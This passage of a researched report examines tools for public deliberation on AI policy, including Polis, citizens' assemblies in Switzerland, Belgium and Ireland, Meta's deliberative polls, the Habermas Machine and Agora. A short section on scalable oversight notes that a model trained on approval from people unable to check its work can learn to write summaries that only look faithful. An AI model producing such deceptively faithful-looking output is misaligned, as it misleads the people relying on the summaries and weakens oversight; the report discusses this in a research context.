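Organised voting is harder to fix because it exploits the protection for minorities. Suppose 20 accounts vote identically and Polis puts them in a group of their own. They can multiply the score of any statement by 21/22 if they all agree with it, or by 1/22 if none of them does. The formula gives the same result for a genuine minority of 20 as for one person with 20 accounts. In its basic form, Polis recognises participants only by a cookie in their browser, so opening more accounts takes little effort. Gelauff excluded only two of 271 conversations over doubts about the integrity of their votes, but a careful campaign would be difficult to spot. Organisers can require people to log in or invite a known sample. Both options give up some of the openness that makes Polis cheap, but that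 is probably worthwhile for a consultation that AI companies would care about.

Community Notes has stronger defences. Its pilot required a verified phone number, and the 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than two-thirds of the time. But this filter also removes people who are often in the minority for good reasons. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could still influence which notes appeared. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives every remaining rater equal influence after adjusting for viewpoint. They propose a version that accounts for rater quality and is meant to resist manipulation better.

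### What language models add

The Polis algorithm uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, which is why it could run in Chinese without changes. Somebody still has to read hundreds or thousands of statements and explain what the groups have in common. Language models can do much of this work. They can sort statements into topics, summarise where people agree and disagree within each topic, and draft new statements for participants to vote on.

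Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built a set of tools called Sensemaker for the first two tasks. Their best-known use was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025, when the surrounding county was preparing a 25-year plan. Thousands of residents, about a tenth of the county, took part in a Polis conversation about its future. Volunteers screened out ideas that were redundant, off-topic or obscene, which left 3,940 unique ones. More than 80% of respondents agreed with 2,370 of them. A planning office would have struggled to read and sort all of that by hand, and few consultations reach one resident in ten. However, the participants chose to take part, so their views may not represent those of the whole county.

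Polis's developers had already tested a language model, Anthropic's Claude, on data from a 2018 Bowling Green conversation. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that limits on how much text the model could take in significantly affected the quality of the results. Current models can read far more, so this problem has probably shrunk. Summaries can also be wrong in ways that have little to do with length. Anyone can check a claim that most residents want more buses against the votes, but a reader has no reason to look for a complaint from 5% of residents that the summary left out.

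The developers also worried about incorrect summaries. Connor says they addressed this by having Claude turn its summaries into short new statements that seemed likely to win consensus, and letting participants vote on them as they would on anyone else's. This is a sensible test of whether people accept what the model wrote, but a weaker test of whether the summary was accurate, because people can agree with a statement that misses their main concern.

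Grossi worries about transparency because, in practice, nobody can retrace the computation behind a language model's summary, so nobody can fully justify it to a citizen who objects. He would use simpler algorithms for important decisions, even if they perform somewhat worse. His standard is reasonable, but Polis doesn't currently meet it either. Gelauff had the source code and the exported votes and still couldn't reproduce the groups Polis reported. Publishing the votes alongside any summary would help in both cases, since critics could then produce their own summaries.

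### Agreement on platitudes

In Bowling Green, 60% of the ideas had the support of more than 80% of respondents. Planners could therefore learn little from 80% agreement about what to do first, though the result can also be read as a sign of a united county. Similarly, in Gelauff's 119 conversations, about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. This may be partly because Polis shows popular statements more often, and partly because people like to write things that others will support. Residents can also vote for lower taxes, better roads and more parks without choosing between them.

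Connor argues that consensus used to mean something people achieved by talking, and that Polis's designers have redefined it as a pattern for a computer to find. In her view, adding language models produces "illusions of consensus", generic statements that many people accept and that hide conflicts of interest. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial because the "consensus" it reported was a set of unconnected statements.

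The Uber conversation gives some support to both sides. One of the statements with the broadest agreement began by calling safety the top priority, which nobody was likely to oppose. Another said that drivers for one of Uber's services should have liability insurance that covers passengers, which is specific enough to become law. Small and colleagues also noticed that topics on which the groups agreed became divisive when worded differently. Both groups wanted fair regulation, for example, but they disagreed about whether Uber already had enough of it. So the method can find agreement with real content, but a high score doesn't show whether a statement has real content or is a platitude. A conversation about AI would immediately face the same problem. Nearly everyone would agree that AI should be safe, but that statement wouldn't constrain anybody. Far fewer might agree to a statement that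 would, such as that a company should hold back a model for six months of outside testing while a rival releases its own.

The Computational Democracy Project, which designed Polis, warns in its guide to the tool about "the danger of engineering false consensus". Small and colleagues concede that Polis is poor at ranking priorities and recommend a different tool, All Our Ideas, which makes people choose between two statements at a time. They also planned to let participants mark the statements that matter most to them. More simply, organisers can write the trade-offs into the opening statements, so that people who vote in favour also agree to give something up.

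They can also publish the disagreements. Alongside the consensus list, Polis reports the statements that best distinguish each group, based on how much more likely its members are to agree than everyone else. In the example with 80 and 20 people, statement 1 comes second for consensus, but members of the larger group are about four times as likely to agree with it. This is as important for understanding that population as the fact that statement 2 is a possible compromise. Another option is to choose a set of statements so that each sizeable group supports some of them. Gelauff cites a randomised trial on a nationally representative sample in which people felt better represented by a summary from a method in this tradition than by one from Polis.

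## What small-group deliberation does to opinions about AI

Participants in a Polis conversation cannot question an expert or answer an objection. Organisers who want people to do both have to bring them together in small groups. On AI, they have mostly used citizens' assemblies, whose members write their own recommendations, and deliberative polls, whose participants rate proposals written by the organisers before and after discussing them.

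### From the first lecture to the final vote

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. It first surveyed 734 residents, then drew 40 members by weighted lottery from the respondents who were free on all four days. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the sequence:

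1. On the first day, members agreed rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI and talked with two members of the national parliament.
2. On the second, they questioned experts and then worked in small groups to write down the issues that mattered most to them. By the evening, after a preference vote, they had eight clusters of issues.
3. On the third, the groups argued over which issues to keep. They settled on five, and a separate group set objectives for each.
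4. On the fourth, the groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and corrected the wording together on a large screen.

Belgium organised a longer panel during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty citizens met for three weekends between February and April 2024. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, the organisers avoided an opening lecture because they thought it would frame the whole debate. Members instead saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications and wrote down questions, which experts answered the next day. On the last weekend, experts criticised the draft text and members voted on each of its nine messages.

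Ireland's exercise was smaller and covered only AI in health care. A patient organisation, IPPOSI, convened a citizens' jury of 24 people from September to December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations.

An ordinary poll can only measure support for options that the pollster thought of. The Swiss exercise illustrates this limit because the survey and the assembly covered the same ground. Survey respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Protecting personal data received 36% of all choices, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9%. The assembly nevertheless made work one of its five issues and proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. It also asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person, an option that few pollsters would have thought to include in a survey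 on AI policy.

In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the 20 proposals deals directly with that risk. The preamble calls for limits on the decisions AI systems can make on their own, without specifying who should set them or how.

Part of the difference may come from who attended. People willing to give up four days had more education than the other respondents and were less often on the political right. An assembly of only 40 members is also too small to measure well how common an opinion is. It can show what informed citizens would propose, and a follow-up poll could show how many other people agree. In Switzerland the survey came first, so nobody asked the wider public about the 20 proposals.

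### What the panels asked for

The three panels had different organisers and experts but made several similar recommendations. The Irish recommendations below come from The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*.

| | Switzerland | Belgium | Ireland (health care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | AI should serve people and not decide for them | People should take part throughout important decisions, not only at the end | AI should work alongside humans and never replace them |
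| Oversight | A federal AI office and an independent audit body | Assessment of AI uses against set criteria, with financial penalties | A statutory regulator that licenses and penalises, and a separate commissioner |
| Public understanding | Courses from childhood onwards and local pools of experts | Teaching in schools and a large public information effort | A commissioner to raise public awareness |

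The Swiss and Belgian panels also both wanted retraining for workers and stronger copyright. The Belgians suggested a tax on profits from the use of AI, similar to the Swiss levy. The panels differed on what to label, with the Swiss proposing to certify human work and the Belgians proposing to mark AI-generated images.

The first row is the least informative because hardly anyone wants AI to replace doctors. A panel can reject the idea without giving anything up, much as people can agree with the platitudes that score well on Polis. Licences and penalties are different because somebody has to pay for them and somebody can break the rules. Separate panels' support for independent oversight is therefore better evidence of a shared demand. But all three panels were in western Europe, and their preference for regulators may be partly a European habit.

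The Belgian panel is also the most relevant to competition between countries. It wanted the EU to invest more in AI, decide faster and help several European companies grow, so that Europe would depend less on foreign companies. It also wanted global agreements on ethics, climate and social justice, which willing countries could sign first, as they did with the treaty banning landmines. Members recognised that such agreements might slow Europe down and benefit other powers, but they asked for a balance without resolving this tension.

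The panel also said it had not reached a fully developed view of AI's effects on the economy and asked for another panel on that subject. It was more confident about deepfakes. Members were surprised that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk and asked for them to be classified as high risk.

### Deliberative polls with AI companies

A deliberative poll surveys participants twice. Between the surveys, they read or watch a briefing, discuss the proposals in small groups, and hear experts answer questions that the groups have agreed on. James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run several of these polls on AI, mostly with Meta. The news site Democracy Technologies reported that the 2023 poll on chatbots was the first that a private company had initiated to collect opinions relevant to its products. That poll's groups had about eight to 12 members, and software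 managed the queue of speakers.

The lab has since applied the method to agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) and to AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the 2024 forum on agents. Polls have also covered legislation. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one on Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

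| Poll | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | 1,108 |
| Meta, agents, October 2024 | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 |
| Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 |
| Meta, AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 in the US and 261 in India | Yes |
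| Six companies, agents, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | None mentioned in the summaries |

The members of a control group answer both surveys but do not deliberate. Opinions can change between surveys for other reasons, so researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. In a German study from 2023, for example, participants became more hostile to chatbots that are as humanlike as possible without the user being told. Their average rating fell by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the control group's fell by 0.5 over the same period. Only the remaining 0.2 could be an effect of deliberation, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

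*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared changes in opinion among participants and controls for 36 proposals in each of four countries. Opinions shifted significantly more among participants in 30 of the 144 cases, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. The largest shift was 1.15 points, and most of the other significant shifts were between 0.4 and 0.7. Smaller shifts may also have been real, but the samples were too small to detect most of them.

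The clearest pattern concerned consent. Support for chatbots that use a person's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.60 in the US and 0.49 in Spain. Support rose when the user knows and can delete the history, by 0.99 points in Spain, 0.57 in Brazil and 0.51 in the US. German opinion moved in the same directions, but not significantly. Participants learned to distinguish between two versions of the same feature, which is roughly what deliberation is supposed to achieve.

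The researchers divided people who had expressed interest into two groups, but only 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group finished both surveys. This probably made the groups less alike. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. The largest German shift was a rise of 1.0 in support for chatbots that rely mainly on national sources, but German participants had started 0.7 below the controls on that proposal, so some of the rise may be a return towards the average.

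In most cases, deliberation made no detectable difference to opinions. Chang and colleagues count these unchanged opinions as findings because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them. An ordinary poll does not show whether people would keep their opinions after such a discussion or made them up on the spot. But the lack of change also means that a poll would often have given a company much the same answer for less money.

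### What changes when people form an opinion

For the poll on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares the American participants with the control group only before deliberation, so the changes it reports afterwards include the effects of anything else that moved opinion in the meantime. Among the large changes, opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and decide when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%.

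Percentages like these can overstate how many people changed sides, because the number without an opinion fell sharply. Few people changed sides on whether governments should decide how people use the glasses in public. Support rose from 32% to 39%, but the share who didn't know or gave no answer fell from 11% to 3%, and opposition barely changed. The average rating rose by only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

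The Indian participants deliberated separately in Hindi. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in both countries wanted users to control what the glasses collect, but differed over government and institutional oversight.

The 2025 forum on AI agents involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but were more open to such uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about a user's culture rather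 than infer it from location or language. Neither summary gives the size of any shift in opinion.

Deliberation may have added little to the finding about approval. Before the forum, the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reported that around eight in ten people in a worldwide consultation preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if that made the systems slower. The forum could still have shown which safeguards would change people's minds and why, which is harder to learn from a questionnaire.

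### People came out more favourable to AI

Wherever organisers measured general attitudes to AI before and after deliberation, the average became more favourable. Across Meta's three forums, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples for which Stanford gives figures. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view at the end. In Belgium, average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that its development was worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8.

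The reported figures on these general attitudes don't include a control group comparison, so they can't separate the effect of deliberation from other possible influences, such as using a chatbot. In the 2023 forum, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points from the first survey to the second. People who tried one because of the event may have liked it, whatever they heard in the discussions.

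Better technical understanding is a less likely explanation. In the American poll on AI glasses, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79% after a weekend of briefing and discussion. But participants learned much less about how the models work. The share who knew how models learn rose from 40% to 47%, and only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before.

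People who came to view AI more favourably still objected to some uses of it. The Americans who ended the poll more positive about AI were also more opposed to glasses that record without being prompted. The Belgian results are harder to reconcile. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5 out of 5, yet the panel warned in its report of rising unemployment, lower pay and a threat to many professions. Members may have thought that governments could manage these dangers. Either way, the scores alone would give a very misleading impression of what the panel wrote.

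### Polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that deliberation can make groups more extreme. If most members already lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will support that side, and people who want the group's approval may move further towards it. On this account, a group mildly worried about AI could end up very worried without learning anything new. Organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people with different views, supplying arguments for both sides and using a moderator.

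The American figures on AI glasses initially appear to support Sunstein. Participants rated 27 proposals about what the glasses may record and who should set the rules. Average ratings changed significantly for 12 proposals, and ten of those averages moved further in the direction they already leaned. Support for user control, for example, rose from 7.9 to 8.6 out of 10.

The same thing would happen if the majority simply had better arguments. A fair test would check whether small groups that started on opposite sides moved apart, which averages for the whole sample can't show. The 2023 results include an important exception, in which there was no initial majority to amplify. In Brazil, Spain and the US, participants' average views on whether chatbots should use past conversations without telling users started almost exactly in the middle, between 5.0 and 5.1. Participants still turned against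 the idea more than the controls did.

Polarisation in the everyday sense means that different parts of the population drift apart. Chang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots and people who did not generally moved closer together. In the poll on AI glasses, urban, suburban and rural Americans differed significantly on ten proposals before deliberation and on only two afterwards. But people with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal before and seven afterwards. The least educated group had only about 14 members, so the education result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that deliberation always brings people together.

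### Organisers, experts and confident speakers

Whoever chooses the experts can influence the result without misleading anyone. Marcel Salathé, one of the main experts at the Swiss assembly, co-directs the EPFL AI Center, which organised, hosted and partly funded the event. His opening talk covered Swiss AI initiatives, among other subjects. In one of its proposals, the assembly then asked for long-term funding for AI research and named both EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to develop.

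Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but that is weak evidence of neutrality because people rarely notice which arguments are missing from a talk. Still, 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so a panel with different experts might well have asked for the same funding.

Companies have more at stake. Meta, which chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, sells AI glasses. Rose, who worked on the forums when he was at Meta, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that using public concerns to shape AI would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". A company could want this for good reasons, but that wish gives organisers a motive to prefer briefings that reassure people. The lab's main safeguard is an advisory committee that vets the materials. Randomly giving some groups different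 experts and briefings would test the effect of framing directly, but none of these exercises did so.

Confident speakers are a similar concern. The Swiss organisers used exercises to make members aware of unequal speaking time, and the members rated respect within the assembly at 10.1 out of 11. Stanford's software prompts quiet people to speak and intervenes if someone is uncivil. More than 90% of the American participants in the poll on AI glasses agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. An automated moderator can stop one participant from dominating, but people may come to distrust the moderator.

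These are all self-reports, and equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence. One abstention in Belgium may be more informative than the averages. A member agreed with the content of a message but abstained because he felt he had had very little chance to join the debate. Other members may have felt the same way and still voted yes.

People can also drop out before the final survey. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in one poll's participant and control groups completed the final survey. If those who disliked the event or found it confusing were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would make deliberation look more successful than it was.

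### How long the effects last

The published results stop with a survey at the end of the event or soon after it, so they cannot show whether people kept their new opinions once they returned to their usual news and conversations. A regulator that wants the considered judgement of a representative group can use the result even if the group's members later forget the arguments. But fading effects would be a serious problem if the aim is a lasting public understanding of AI.

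Opinions in the wider population can also change faster than those of a small panel. Before deliberation, 50% of American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% in the 2025 sample. Deliberation raised the 2025 figure to 47%, still below the 2023 starting point. The comparison is rough because the two samples contained different people and the technology had changed, but it suggests that even a well-run poll on AI goes out of date within a couple of years.

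### Questions that were not on the agenda

None of these exercises asked participants to decide whether companies should build frontier AI at all, or how fast. Their questions are useful for product designers, but all of them assume that the products will exist. The Belgian organisers asked what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Meta's forums asked how chatbots and agents should behave, and the Irish jury considered AI in health care. The industry-wide forum took up questions that "the AI industry is considering", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

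The Swiss and Belgian members had more freedom, since they chose many of their own topics. The Swiss warned that AI might be developing too fast for politics, but they asked politicians to hurry rather than developers to slow down. A poem in the Belgian report includes the line "a world without AI is gone". Both panels probably saw a halt as outside their task, because a regional assembly has no obvious way to stop a company in California, though they may have considered one and rejected it.

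A deliberative poll could ask whether companies should stop training more capable models, with the strongest arguments from developers and their critics in the briefing. Participants would also have to hear what might happen if a rival country went ahead, a kind of trade-off that short surveys handle badly. Such a poll would probably need a sponsor other than the companies whose work it might delay.

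## Using AI to draft common ground

Even in a group as small as the Swiss assembly, somebody has to write the first draft of a joint statement, and that person can unintentionally favour their own side. Some researchers have so far addressed this by having a language model write the draft, so that participants only have to explain what they think and what is wrong with it. The researchers want to find common ground, meaning statements that people with different views can accept even if none of them would have chosen those words.

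The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team built and named after the philosopher. Its participants never talk to one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) calls it a "caucus mediator", after the practice in which a mediator meets people privately before proposing something they might all accept.

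### From five opinions to one statement

1. Each member of a group of up to five spends about five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model compares each candidate with one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank all 16. It repeats this for every member.
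4. The program holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners. The participants rank these themselves, and a real election under the same rule picks one.
6. Participants privately write critiques of the winner. The models use them to produce revised statements in the same way, and participants rank those too.
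7. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole loop takes about 15 minutes per question.

The researchers trained the models on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups. The larger model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly. For the smaller one, the researchers broke each person's ranking into pairs, such as "A above B", and trained the model to give every statement a score *s* for that person, so that

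**chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)**

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The researchers had modified the session so that the four candidate statements came from different versions of the system, some without the simulated election or the special training. The full version's statement won the first round. It mentioned possible benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it, and it proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the participants had suggested.

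The revised statements differed from the first winner only in minor details, and this time the winner came from a version without the simulated election. One participant had dropped out by then. At the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and the one who had dropped out still disagreed.

A mediator is supposed to find compromises that nobody has thought of, so the turnout proposal can count as a success. But the software also added an idea to the agenda, and the one remaining dissenter may not have had a say in the revision. This was a single session in an unusual format, so it illustrates the procedure better than its typical results.

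### The experiments

In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part, including those who supplied the training data. The main tests were as follows.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure, three cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | People preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64–68% of the time |
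| Revision with and without critiques | 245 in 50 groups | Statements that used the critiques ranked higher |
| Reading other people's opinions, no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement within groups did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose, as in the three cohorts |

The researchers picked the human mediators at random from the participants, trained them and promised them a bonus for each statement that won. The machine's lead of 56% to 44% over these mediators is modest, and professionals might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised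 the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues attribute the high endorsement mostly to the simulated election. So predicting what each person would accept seems to matter more than writing well. The small, specially trained model also predicted this better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers only prompted. This result might not hold for current models, which are far more capable.

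To measure division, the researchers asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position, then subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60, so a higher score means more agreement. The average score rose by about eight points, the same as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

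Many people accepted a common text without changing their minds. Participants reported no change in their view in 60% of cases, and in 67% they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. They must therefore have done both in at least a quarter of cases.

The convergence may not require AI. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge, but an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Writing privately and then reacting to a proposal meant for the whole group could be what reduces division.

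### How much weight the minority gets

A system that maximises approval could side with the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to convert text into lists of numbers. For each proposal, they drew a line from a sentence rejecting it to a sentence endorsing it, which gave every opinion and group statement a position on the line. If the majority's opinions sit at 0 and the minority's at 100, a statement at 29 gives the minority 29% of the weight.

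Minorities made up 29% of their group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first draft leans towards the majority, so the minority objects, and the revision incorporates those objections. The measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed with the proposal.

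Participants, however, tended to move toward the majority position. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%, so a minority can lose members even when it gains influence over the text.

The virtual assembly tested whether opinions in separate groups would shift in the same direction. The Sortition Foundation chose 200 people to mirror the UK's population, and they spent an hour a week for three weeks on nine questions, none about AI. On five of the nine, the groups' opinions shifted in the same direction. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but views on Brexit did not change.

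Good arguments could explain why opinions in so many groups shifted in the same direction, but so could the software that drafted statements for all of them. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and later changes of opinion (p = 0.15), but the estimate leaned towards one, so a small influence remains possible. Even a small influence would matter if a single system drafted statements for thousands of groups.

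The assembly did not hear from experts, and the machine does not check facts. If participants are misinformed, the statement they agree on may be wrong. Tessler and colleagues would therefore use the machine as one part of a longer process that includes expert testimony, which a consultation on AI would need.

### From five people to a thousand

In groups of five, a human mediator is nearly as good as an AI, so the case for using AI depends on larger groups. The amount of text that leading models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, and a model can now easily read 1,000 opinions. Checking its summary is harder, because 1,000 opinions of 65 words each are as long as a short novel. Somebody would have to read them all to find out whether the summary includes an opinion that nobody expressed or leaves out one shared by 80 people.

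AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight, where people have to supervise work that is too long or difficult to check directly. Training can make the problem worse. If a model learns from people's approval and those people cannot check its work, it can learn to write summaries that only look faithful.

Tessler and colleagues borrow two remedies from that field. One is to have a second model point out possible errors, which helped people find more flaws in summaries in a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues. The other is to split the task into pieces that a person can check. Their example is a group of 1,000 residents:

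1. The residents form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine finds common ground at each table.
2. It then treats the tables as participants, in ten clusters of ten, and looks for common ground within each cluster.
3. Finally, it does the same for the ten clusters.

This produces 111 statements, and a person can check each one against only ten shorter texts. Residents could also see at which level their concern was left out.

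The weakness is that later layers cannot easily recover what the first one leaves out. Suppose 100 people share a concern and one of them sits at each table. If every table's statement omits it as a lone opinion, the concern disappears. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, they would dominate ten statements. In the extreme case where each statement follows its majority, 216 people could decide the outcome for 1,000 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes this very unlikely. The extra weight for minorities would help with the omitted concern, but nobody knows whether that effect would last through several layers. Tessler and colleagues offer the scheme as an idea that still needs testing.

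### Agora, where people do the drafting

In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person rather than an AI drafts the policy, and a model predicts how others would respond. An AI interviewer first spoke to 90 people in the US, with a mix of political views, about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. The user writes a policy on one of these topics, and GPT-4.1 estimates each interviewee's support from their transcript. The program shows the interviewees as 90 figures along a line from 0% to 100% support. Clicking on a figure plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person describing, in their own voice, the experiences and reasons behind their view. The user can then revise the policy and watch the figures move.

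The program is meant to teach people how to find consensus, not to produce a group's decision. In a randomised study of 44 students, some used the full program while others saw only how the spread of support changed. Those who used the full program reported being better at seeing other perspectives, and their statements acknowledged more viewpoints. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and the improvement in seeing other perspectives was self-reported.

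The predictions are also less certain than their 82% match with the interviewees' real votes suggests, because those votes were on the two original policies. Users are judged on amended versions, which the interviewees never voted on, so users may partly be learning how to get favorable predictions from GPT-4.1. Still, Agora has one clear advantage over the Habermas Machine in that people hear why others disagree with them.

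### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves is a €1 million trial by the think tank Demos that combines mass participation online with deliberation in a smaller group. Google's charitable arm funded it, though the first pilot did not use Google's technology. That pilot asked residents of Camden, in London, about care for adults who are old, ill or disabled. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases:

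1. In autumn 2025, more than 1,200 residents wrote what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. The project team grouped their answers into ten themes.
2. The Sortition Foundation drew a panel from those who wanted to continue, and 41 people took part. They heard experts, ranked the themes and proposed actions, which the team condensed to 71.
3. More than 550 residents commented on a summary.
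4. Thirty panel members returned to write what they expected from individuals, the community, care workers, the council and the government. These expectations won between 83% and 97% support, above the 73% that the panel had set as its threshold for consensus.

The software contributed much less than the organisers had planned. The first phase ran on Remesh, but the council did not use Remesh's predicted votes because it still had technical questions about them. A second tool, PSi, was supposed to run small audio discussions without human facilitators, but it still needed some, and staff had to check its AI analysis by hand. With 71 actions to get through, participants had only ten minutes per round, and the council concluded that the ranking lacked rigour. Hardly anyone used a third tool, a chatbot that answered questions from trusted documents. The last phase ran on Zoom alone.

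Residents drafted the final expectations themselves, so Waves did not test the Habermas Machine. Waves does suggest that AI tools that look promising in a demonstration can fail in an ordinary consultation, and that a well-run panel can reach agreement without them. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff time, which is not especially high for a single borough. Repeating the human-led process for a whole country, or for many countries at once, would be much harder.

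### What people lose by not meeting

Participants using the Habermas Machine can question only the draft, although Habermas's own rules for argument let anyone question anyone else's claim. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement and confines people to a private space where they do little but write and rate opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise recommends using AI to strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

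Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy frees people from pressure to please others. Their participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt pushed towards a view. Meeting in person also excludes everyone who is not in the room. But the researchers accept that trust and empathy are hard to build when people take part privately, and that an agreement may not last without them.

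Camden's experience partly supports the critics. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a facilitator reports that several participants wanted to see one another during the audio discussions, and that starting with video helped them form relationships. Some groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first, although at least 83% of participants felt able to share their ideas. A reasonable compromise is for people to meet and the machine to draft between meetings. Tessler and colleagues suggest that human facilitators could edit its drafts before anyone else sees them.

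### Bland statements

Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from a large group might produce short, bland statements. This didn't seem to happen in groups of five, since raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, but larger groups have less in common. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a joint statement for the agents on Habermolt and found that none was best at both representing the opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on.

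People also write bland statements. The panel in Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) expected individuals to treat their neighbours with respect and kindness. In the second phase, its highest-ranked action was for the council to bring more care in-house, which would take work away from private providers. That idea does not appear in any of the seven headings for the panel's final expectations of the council. The ranking was rushed, so the panel may have had good reasons to drop the idea. The council also acknowledges that some groups ran out of time to resolve their disagreements.

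Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can include an agreed account of what the group disagrees about. Drafting such accounts is probably the best use of this kind of system for AI policy, because a legislator would learn more from a statement of where agreement ends than from a platitude about safety. Organisers would have to ask for these statements, because a system that only maximises approval is unlikely to produce them. They could also have raters score how specific each statement is, as Ravi and colleagues do for Agora.

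### When the model misjudges someone

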